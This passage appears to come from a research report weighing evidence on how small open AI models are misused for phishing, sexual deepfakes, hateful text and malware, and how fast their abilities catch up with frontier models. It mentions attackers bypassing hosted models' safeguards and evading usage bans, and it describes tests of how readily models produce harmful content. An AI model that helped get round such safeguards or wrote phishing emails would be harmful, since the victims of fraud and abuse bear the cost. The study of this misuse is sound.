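Much better evidence came in 2026, when Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). They used only open models on their own hardware for the personalised emails, because they assumed an attacker would want to avoid a provider's attention. About half the employees had public information online that the models could use, and the rest received only generic emails.

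| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by open models | with public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | with public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | with public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, human template | with public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, either kind | without public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

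Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% for generic emails to 10.0% of personalised emails sent. But the 3.9% comes mostly from people without public information, who clicked less often on generic emails and never received a personalised one. A fairer comparison includes only people with public information. Among them, the two generic emails together got 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%, while the rate for delivered personalised emails was 10.4%, about 1.8 times as high.

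The open models also did much worse than the human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing who worked from the same kind of public information. Even allowing for the small number of emails the researcher wrote, the human click rate was probably at least 17%. This contradicts Heiding's trial, where the AI emails did as well as the human ones. Weaker models may be part of the reason, but the human here also wrote each email individually, so comparing the two trials can't isolate the effect of the model. Their overall click rates can't be compared either, because Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails and the German staff had just been warned about phishing.

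An open model with 3 billion parameters extracted information from web pages, and open models with 14 billion did the rest, including the writing. The 14-billion models are above the 10-billion limit for a small model, but at 4 bits per parameter the weights of each take up 7 GB and would fit on many laptops. In early tests, smaller models often struggled to write well-structured emails that suited the recipient. The team improved its local models by training them further on examples invented by GPT-4o, so a large model also contributed to this result.

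The same model wrote all the personalised emails, so the trial doesn't show how click rates vary with model size. The closest it came to comparing sizes was a supporting task in which models had to choose one option from a list and answer in a fixed format. One model with 1 billion parameters succeeded in all 100 attempts, and another of the same size in only nine. Two models with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 66 and 97. Reliability at this kind of task seems to depend as much on the particular model as on its size.

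### When personal details help and when they hurt

Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information clicked on a personalised email, compared with more than 12% of those with little or moderate information. When the models had more information about a recipient, they paraphrased more and strayed further from the facts. People with large public profiles may also be warier in general, but their click rate on generic emails was only slightly lower than other people's.

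In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied the pretext of a phishing email, the invented reason for sending it. They showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about the recipient's job, and collected 1,436 ratings. Each extra level of detail raised an email's convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100. It also raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the least detailed emails to the most detailed (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Participants said that details matching their work made an email credible, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

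These were stated intentions in a survey where everyone knew the emails were fake, so they can't predict clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings and similarly found that emails that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion. Neither result is direct evidence about small models. But if wrong details reveal that an email is fake, a model that makes more factual mistakes should benefit less from personalisation, and a very small one might do better with a generic message.

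Political persuasion is a particularly poor guide to how much personalisation helps scams. Personalisation added only 0.43 points to persuasion in Hackenburg's conversations. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personalisation probably helps scams more because knowing someone's field of work makes a fake conference invitation look real, whereas knowing their age and party does not improve an argument about pensions.

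### Fake voices and faces

Voice and image generators can be far smaller than language models. Puri cites a 2024 test by Warren and colleagues in which listeners recognised about 60% of synthetic recordings. Some of those recordings came from MelGAN, a speech generator with fewer than 10 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it is about 20 MB, smaller than many phone apps. Puri also cites a 2023 test by Bray and colleagues in which people identified faces made by StyleGAN2 about 60% of the time. StyleGAN2 is an image generator with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

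Someone guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so a score of 60% means recognising only a fifth of the images and guessing the rest. The viewers in Bray's test therefore had only a slight ability to tell real images from fake ones. The 60% for voices is harder to interpret because it depends on how often listeners also called real voices fake. If they did so 60% of the time too, they couldn't tell real voices from fake ones at all.

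Neither test measured impersonation. MelGAN performs only the last stage of speech synthesis, turning a description of a sound into audio, so a complete voice-cloning system needs other parts. StyleGAN2 generates faces of people who don't exist. That could help someone who needs a photograph for a false profile, but without the model they could use a stolen photograph, which is free and looks real. The main advantage of a generated face is that nobody can trace it to a real person.

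A fraudulent phone call also differs from a listening test, because a worried parent isn't listening for signs of synthesis but does know how their child normally sounds and can ring back. Both generators date from around 2019, and current ones of similar size probably produce better fakes. Even the old results show that a limit of 10 billion parameters, which makes sense for language models, is a poor guide to the risk from synthetic voices and faces.

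### Quality per message and cost per message

A model that writes worse than a person can still find more victims by writing more emails. In the German trial, the researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 of them, which brought 24 clicks. The open models took about 45 seconds per email on one data-centre chip. In the same time they could have written about 930 emails, which would have brought 97 clicks at the measured click rate of 10.4%.

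The more important baseline for fraud is a template, which takes no time per recipient. A rough comparison needs assumptions about costs and click rates. Czybik and colleagues estimate that composing a personalised email with local models costs 3 cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending any email costs about 1 cent, and they value a writer's time in a low-wage country at $5.47 an hour. The click rates are those of the German employees with public information.

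| Method | Clicks per 1,000 emails | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 59 | $0.01 | $0.17 |
| Personalised by open models | 104 | $0.04 | $0.39 |
| Personalised by a person | 242 | $0.65 | $2.67 |

The template remains the cheapest way to get a click. Someone with an unlimited supply of addresses would do better to send more copies of it than to pay for personalisation. The model has an advantage when targets are limited, as when a criminal wants to get into one particular organisation. Among the roughly 4,000 employees with public information, the template would get about 235 clicks, while personalised emails would get about 417 for an extra $120. Writing each email by hand would get even more clicks but take one person about 470 hours.

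Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they had no data on how many clicks earn the criminal money, so they borrowed rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from ordinary online marketing. They also estimated that building their system would take 260 hours of skilled work. Depending on the rate, a criminal would need about 2,900 to 54,000 targets to recover that cost. A beginner who can't build such a system gets much less out of the model than these trials suggest.

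Small models are barely cheaper. Heiding's hosted models cost about 4 cents per email and Czybik's local ones about 3. The safeguards on the hosted models did not stop Heiding's team, so the local model's main advantage is privacy, as in hacking. The saving would matter more in long conversations, where a model has to write many replies to people, most of whom never pay, but none of these trials measured that.

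Sending many emails also gives defenders more chances to spot a pattern. The university's spam filter and security system flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested them, and the main trial bypassed the filter, so its click rates don't account for emails that a filter would block. But the campaign reused a small set of sender names, and Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have caught the emails by those names once someone had noticed the pattern. Defenders can also use models to detect phishing. In Heiding's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, enough that an office would soon switch it off, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 18.

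## What is known of small models in real harassment, fraud and malware

Records of real cases show what offenders have done with models, while phishing trials and hacking tests show what a model could do for them. But investigators seldom learn which model an offender used. The clearest record is of fake sexual images of real people, which small image generators have produced since 2019.

### Fake sexual images

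DeepNude, an app that appeared in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. According to Puri, it used a variant of pix2pix, a model that converts one kind of image into another. The standard pix2pix has about 54 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model. The developer withdrew the app within days of the first press reports, but copies had already spread, and Puri says clones still contribute to sexual extortion.

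Newer generators draw a picture from a written description. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model released in 2022, have about 1 billion parameters, which take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. A small add-on file lets such a model draw a particular person, and many users share these files online.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 customised models with a "celebrity" tag on one sharing site up to December 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times in about two years. The tag was used loosely, as more than 1,000 of the models also had a tag for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Making such a model took a few photographs and a consumer-grade computer. The researchers labelled a separate sample by hand and found about 2,000 models of real people, 96% of whom were women.

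These figures measure access to the models, not what people do with them. One download might lead to no sexual images or to thousands. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but the site forbids suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to leave these tags off models meant for that use.

The hand-labelled sample includes two families of base model, which allows a rough comparison by size. Flux came out in August 2024, so its figures cover only about five months.

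| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Customised models examined | Share depicting a real person | Their share of downloads on the sharing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 1 to 8 | 10,991 | 7% | 8.5% |
| Flux | 12 | 4,358 | 29% | 21% |

People who wanted to depict real individuals evidently preferred Flux, which is slightly too large to count as a small model. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to its better images and the lower cost of customising it. Its size may have contributed to the image quality. But this kind of abuse began with much smaller models, and deepfakes based on Stable Diffusion still had slightly more total downloads than those based on Flux.

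### Why the baseline is photo editing

A search engine can't supply a nude image of a classmate if none exists, so the baseline for this harm is manual editing in a program such as Photoshop, which Hawkins and colleagues name as the earlier method, or paying someone else to do it. A convincing edit takes practice and time, and hiring an editor costs money and means another person knows about it.

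For someone who can't edit photographs, an image generator probably raises the chance of making a convincing fake from near zero to near certainty. No other harm considered so far offers such a large gain from such a small model. This gain is why Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable. Nobody has measured it in a trial, which would be hard to run ethically.

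The task also demands little of the model. A fake image can humiliate someone if it looks plausible on a phone to people who know the victim, even if an expert would spot it. It can cause harm despite a flaw such as an odd shadow, whereas a chemical procedure fails if one step is wrong.

Many offenders probably never download a model, because they can use websites and apps instead. Some of those services may run open models. Hawkins and colleagues note that closed models are often harder to use for this purpose because their providers filter the output, which makes open models the more likely choice. However, the services rarely disclose which models they use.

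Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. That figure partly reflects how far news of each image spreads, because a single notorious image in a school of 1,000 could account for hundreds of such answers.

### Counts of child abuse images

The most careful counts are of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. AI-generated material is still a small part of what the charity handles.

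Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that a charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The 40% rise starts from a low year. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the combined total of images and videos for 2025 at 14% above the 2024 total, which implies about 7,040 items in 2024, all but 13 of them still images. The number of images therefore seems to have fallen by more than a third in 2025, while the number of videos multiplied, before rising sharply in 2026. The totals also depend on where analysts look and how much time they have, so they are weak evidence of how much material exists.

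Reports from children have also risen. A British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves blocked online received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these include images someone may have edited by hand, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

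None of these counts shows which generator was used, though court records occasionally do. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abuse images of children. Every version of Stable Diffusion then publicly available for download had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The case links a small model to a specific alleged crime, which almost no record of fraud or hacking does, but one prosecution can't show how common such use is.

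According to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), it is now illegal in Britain to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material. The law applies regardless of a model's size.

### Hateful text

People can also use language models to write threats, slurs or false accusations that harass others. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how readily 17 open models write such material. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each, and collected 1,700 responses. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, for information about untraceable guns, and for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them.

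No open model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The models produced harmful content 14% of the time when asked for Holocaust denial, 44% when asked about synagogues and 68% when asked about guns.

The smallest models tended to comply, but their answers were often incoherent. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 billion parameters refused least often, yet one of its answers was partly nonsense. Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters produced off-topic text. Its 14-billion-parameter version wrote better answers but repeated stereotypes from the prompt, while Phi-4, a newer model of about the same size, more often refused or redirected the user. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters produced the most harmful content. Size therefore seems to have affected whether a model could write a usable answer, while training seems to have affected whether it refused.

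ADL combined three rates into a "guardrail score":

score = a × refusal rate + b × (1 − harmful rate) + c × (1 − evasion rate)

Here a, b and c are weights that add up to 1 and vary between prompts. An evasion is a response that gives the information with a disclaimer, such as a claim that it is for educational purposes. Phi-4 had the highest score among the open models, 84 out of 100, and Gemma 3 had the lowest, 57. ADL left out gpt-oss-20b, which scored 99 by refusing almost everything.

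The formula can give an incoherent model a high score. If the three weights are equal, a model that never refuses but writes only harmless gibberish would score 0 + 33 + 33, or about 67, ten points above Gemma 3. The software also looked for harmful content by searching for words such as "kill" and "racist", which can appear in an answer that condemns violence or racism. ADL's staff reviewed responses as well, but ADL accepts that some may be in the wrong category and calls the work exploratory.

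The scores also do not separate open models from closed ones as clearly as ADL's conclusions suggest. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, nine points below Phi-4.

The bigger gap is between writing hateful text and harming someone with it. ADL sent nothing to anybody. A person who wants to abuse a stranger can already write an insult or copy one, so a model that writes insults adds little to their ability. In the synagogue test, most of the addresses the models gave were wrong, so someone relying on a model would have done worse than someone using an online map. ADL replies that the real concern is how easy it was to get a response. That is a fair criticism of the models' training, but we can learn little about uplift from how readily a model complies.

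A model could still help a harasser by producing many different messages. Alfarizy and colleagues measured a speed of 115 word fragments per second on a laptop, so a message of 60 fragments would take about half a second. Varied messages are harder for a platform to filter than copies of one message, and they might make a target believe that many people sent them. But a harasser also needs accounts that the platform hasn't blocked, and would run out of those long before running out of messages. ADL's tests don't measure any of these factors.

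### Fraud and malware, case by case

Few records of fraud or malware include the name of a model. In most of those that do, the model has well over 10 billion parameters or its developer keeps its size secret.

| Case | Model | Parameters (billions) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, by its developer's account | 6 | About 200 paying customers |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 | Hackers used it against Ukrainian government bodies |
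| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | University prototype, no real attack |
| HONESTCUE, 2025 | Gemini | undisclosed | Probably still in testing |
| PROMPTSPY, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | undisclosed | Malware for Android phones |
| Login-bypass exploit, 2026 | unidentified | unknown | Google warned the software's maker before a planned mass attack |

WormGPT is the only one that probably ran on a small model. Its developer sold it on a hacking forum as a chatbot without restrictions, for €500 to €5,000. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2023), the developer said that WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch and that roughly 200 customers had paid. At the lowest price, that would be €100,000 in sales.

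Sales of WormGPT show demand, but they don't show that it helped anyone commit a crime they couldn't have committed without it. The security company SlashNext had WormGPT write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result remarkably persuasive. SlashNext sells protection against such emails, and it judged this one by reading it, without testing it on recipients. WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security that it was no different from any other uncensored AI. If that is right, its customers could have got the same help from a free model.

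The figure of 6 billion parameters is also the developer's own claim, and sellers in this market have reasons to exaggerate. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a criminal service that was advertised as an independent model but actually relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LameHug, was used in real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that it reached Ukrainian executive bodies in July 2025 through emails that appeared to come from a ministry. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls it the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live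 operation.

The model's part in the attack was modest. It wrote short commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents from it. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, as malware authors normally do. Having a model write them during the attack may make the malware harder to recognise, but it doesn't obviously let the attackers do anything new. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes this kind of malware as nascent.

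The case is also weak evidence about models that run at home. The malware sent its requests over the internet to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, probably using stolen access keys, which the company can block. At 4 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model would take up 16 GB, which would be hard to hide on an office computer. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's analysts are closely watching the malware's reliance on an open model. Their concern is understandable, because attackers could move such a model to their own server.

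The security company ESET mistook a research prototype, PromptLock, for real malware. In August 2025 ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that New York University researchers had made it. They had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during testing without clearly marking it as academic work. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, it did not work outside the laboratory.

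ESET had been more careful than many of the headlines. The company said PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, according to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), who built the prototype, found in *Ransomware 3.0* that open models could write working ransomware components and carry an attack through its stages without human involvement. But the model that ESET identified, gpt-oss-20b, is not a small one, and the experiment is evidence about its ability rather than about criminal use. In November 2025 Google included PromptLock in its table of new AI malware with the label "experimental", so a simple count of the rows would include a university project as a threat.

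### The cases from 2026

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a more serious case, in which criminals planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and this may have prevented the attack.

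Google is highly confident that the criminals used a model to find the flaw and write the code to exploit it, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini, but it can't say which model it was. Many models write in that style, so it is hard to infer the model's size from the code. The method also misses any criminal who removes these features first.

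The same edition describes how hackers get access to commercial models. They register accounts automatically, pool them and route requests through intermediaries, partly to get round usage limits and avoid bans. Running a small model on their own computers would spare them this effort, so the fact that they still make it suggests that small models aren't good enough for their purposes. This is the most useful hint in the Google material about the value of small models to capable attackers, but it doesn't show whether small models are good enough for people with simpler needs, such as a fraudster who wants a hundred polite emails.

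### Do rising fraud losses show the effect of AI?

People often fill the gap in the case records with fraud statistics. Puri cites the $2.9 billion in losses to business email scams that the FBI recorded for 2023, and says the FBI named generative AI as a key driver. Puri also cites SlashNext's figure of a 1,265% increase in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT.

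The timing looks less suggestive over a longer period. The FBI's annual reports give these losses from business email scams:

| Year | Reported losses | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.87 billion | |
| 2021 | $2.40 billion | +28% |
| 2022 | $2.74 billion | +14% |
| 2023 | $2.95 billion | +7% |
| 2024 | $2.77 billion | −6% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Losses grew fastest before then, grew more slowly in 2023 and fell in 2024. This trend is poor evidence that AI increased losses, but it doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because losses might have fallen further without it.

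The SlashNext figure doesn't fit well with these. An increase of 1,265% is nearly 14 times as many phishing messages, while losses from one of the most expensive kinds of email fraud rose by 7%. Perhaps most of the extra messages failed, or SlashNext got better at detecting them. Either way, a count of messages doesn't show who or what wrote them.

It helps to break the total into its parts:

reported losses = attempts × success rate × average loss × share of losses that victims report.

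AI might raise the first two. Inflation, larger companies and bigger invoices raise the average loss, and publicity raises the share reported. If the average loss and the share reported each rise by 10%, reported losses rise by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21) with no increase in the number of victims.

Surveys can mislead in a similar way. Puri cites one by the security company McAfee in which 25% of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Suppose each person has 20 friends and relatives who would tell them about such a scam. If a fraction p of people had experienced one, the share answering yes would be 1 − (1 − p)²¹, which is 25% when p is about 1.4%. Victims may also be wrong that the voice was AI-generated, since people in listening tests often fail to tell cloned voices from real ones.

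Even a proven link between AI and fraud losses would not show what size of model was used, because fraudsters can use a hosted chatbot as easily as a small model. A better test of the link would be whether fraud rose most where models should help most. Google's analysts note that models let attackers write fluently in languages they don't speak. If this fluency increases fraud, losses should have risen faster in countries whose languages few foreign scammers know than in English-speaking ones. Investigators would still need to examine fraudsters' computers to find out whether small models were responsible.

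### Why the record is lopsided

Hosted models are overrepresented in the case records because providers report misuse of their own services and have no log of what people do with a small model at home. Puri notes that attack reports rarely name the models involved. PROMPTSTEAL was an exception because the malware contained the model's name. If its developers had instead used the same model to help write ordinary malware, the finished file might have shown no sign of it.

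Public cases can understate the use of small local models if investigators identify those models less often than hosted ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 criminals use hosted models and 100 use small local ones, and that investigators identify the model in 20% of the hosted cases but only 1% of the local ones. The public record would then contain 20 hosted cases and one local case. A reader who generalized from those cases would conclude that about 95% of the criminals used hosted models, when only half did.

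But a lack of documented cases doesn't show that criminals are secretly using small models. The evidence would look much the same if they had tried small models and found them useless. The recorded cases also tend to overstate real use, because security companies sell protection against the threats they announce, forum sellers boast about their products, and researchers' prototypes can be mistaken for crimes.

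Image abuse is better documented than fraud, partly because people publicly share customised image models, with names, tags and download counts. Fraudsters don't need to customise a language model, since an off-the-shelf one can already write an ordinary email. The difference in documentation therefore reflects how visible each harm is as well as how common. Police could narrow the gap by recording which models they find on seized computers, as the prosecutors did in Wisconsin.

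## How quickly abilities reach models that run at home

Most tests of small models are old by the time anyone acts on them, so it is more useful in the long run to know how long an ability takes to get from a frontier model to one that runs at home. In the retest of RAND's hacking challenges, agents built on frontier models from February 2026 solved every challenge. If laptop models reach that level within a year, today's reassuring results will soon be out of date, whereas a five-year delay would give defenders time to prepare.

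This delay, called the lag, differs between three classes of open model. The best open models of any size need a rack of data-centre chips. Models with up to about 40 billion parameters fit on one gaming graphics card, and those under 10 billion run on an ordinary laptop. Most published lags are for the best open models, which hardly anyone can run at home.

### Measuring a lag

The usual method matches scores:

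lag = date an open model reaches a score − date a frontier model first reached it

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December 2026. Its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, figures taken on release day understate the average.

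The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this problem by repeating the comparison for every day from January to late May 2026. It uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the best open models were four months behind on average. Its matching rule is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up unless the frontier model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

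A rough calculation also supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years).

Even the longer figure may understate the lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also describes only how long ago frontier models first had the abilities that open models match now. The next ability could take more or less time to reach open models.

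### Hacking by the best open models

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest, and only eight need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

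Open models did worse on a long attack. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best closed models for hacking.

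AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Like the practice machines in other studies, the network had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's figure for October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

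A six-month delay gives little protection if the ability is dangerous. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can finish, and that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). The lag makes little difference for a job that both kinds of model can easily do, such as writing an email.

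None of these models runs on a home computer. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in Raschka's comparison, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that run on a single top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The software and the text being processed take up some of the card's 32 GB of memory, leaving about 23 GB for the model. That is enough for about 40 billion parameters at a little over 4 bits each.

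Epoch drew one trend line through the best models that fit on such a card and another through frontier models, then measured the average distance between the lines rather than matching individual models.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions across many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
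| LM Arena (people choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on tests where people judge the answers. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer than test scores suggest. But models that run on gaming graphics cards were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

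The 40-billion limit also assumes fairly short texts. A model that reasons at length before answering may produce 20,000 tokens (word fragments). By Epoch's figures, keeping track of them would take about 16 GB of memory, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters. The models with the best scores are often the ones that reason longest, so some of them would be awkward to run on the card with the long reasoning that earned them those scores.

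Epoch lists no newer estimate for this class, but its index allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost the same score 11 months earlier, at the end of March 2025. This is only one model, its score has a wide margin of error, and Epoch tested a hosted version that may differ from the one people can download. Still, the 11-month gap falls within the range of six to 12 months.

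In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman, an enthusiast for home models, predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 gaming card would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 matches frontier models from February 2026 on AISI's short tasks, so his forecast implies that models on the card would trail the frontier by about 22 months, well beyond Epoch's range.

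### Models under 10 billion parameters

No one appears to have published a lag for models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Epoch's data from August 2025 include scores for several of these models, which can be matched by hand to those of closed models. Each lag in this table is measured from the first closed model in Epoch's data that scored at least as high.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Released | GPQA Diamond | Lag | MMLU-Pro | Lag |
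|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | 8.2 | May 2025 | 61.0% | 8.5 months | 74% | 12.5 months |
| MiMo RL 0530 | 7.8 | June 2025 | 60.6% | 8.8 months | 58.6% | 15.2 months |
| Hunyuan 7B | 7.5 | August 2025 | 60.1% | 10.7 months | 57.8% | 17.2 months |
| Hunyuan 4B | 4.2 | August 2025 | 61.1% | 10.7 months | 51.9% | 17.2 months |

On these tests, small models were roughly 9 to 17 months behind. The lag was longer on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects and so depends more on stored knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a model with 4 billion parameters scored as well as one twice its size.

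These matches are sensitive to small differences in score and to which models the data include. EXAONE Deep, with 7.8 billion parameters, scored 62.6% on GPQA Diamond in March 2025. The first closed model in the data to beat that is OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which gives a lag of three and a half months. Had EXAONE Deep scored 0.6 points lower, it would have matched o1-mini, and the lag would have been six months. The data also leave out o1-preview, a stronger model that OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini, and including it would also make the lag six months. Some scores come from the models' own developers, whose figures Epoch finds slightly higher than those of outside testers.

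Many small models have no score on Epoch's broader index, but Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, has 119.5 points. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, has 126.0. Fifteen months after GPT-4, the small model still scored lower, although the margins of error overlap.

The small models in these comparisons are also out of date. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists newer ones, such as Nanbeige 4.1 3B, released in February 2026. Without matched scores for these models, nobody can say whether the lag for laptops has shrunk since 2025. General scores wouldn't show whether the lag has shrunk for hacking, and AISI's tests haven't covered models of this size.

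### A tenfold fall in size

Another way to measure the spread of abilities is to track how small a model can be and still reach a fixed score. Puri, a researcher at RAND, did this with more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

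The direction of this trend is clear, but the rate is less certain. A score of 35% is modest, since the best model on the leaderboard had 52%. The fall is "more than" tenfold in the paper's summary but "as much as" tenfold in its conclusion. The measure also depends on what people upload. Once one 7-billion-parameter model passes 35%, hobbyists may post dozens of variants of it, which lower the figure without any further advance. Although the paper is from January 2026, Epoch notes that the leaderboard stopped in February 2025, so the tenfold fall probably describes 2024.

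Consumer hardware could handle nearly all of Puri's simulated campaigns, which followed real cases. One copied a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. Another copied a fraud that cost Ubiquiti more than $46 million, with ten emails to each of about 1,000 employees. The others involved producing 100,000 fake nude images in about a month and answering a caller in a cloned voice within a second or two.

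The result is hardly surprising, because the text campaigns need so little computation. At 100 tokens (word fragments) each, 65,000 posts come to 6.5 million tokens. Alfarizy and colleagues measured 115 tokens a second on a laptop. At that speed, writing the posts would take about 16 hours, and the original campaign lasted two weeks. Puri also allowed for large errors by widening the estimates tenfold in each direction.

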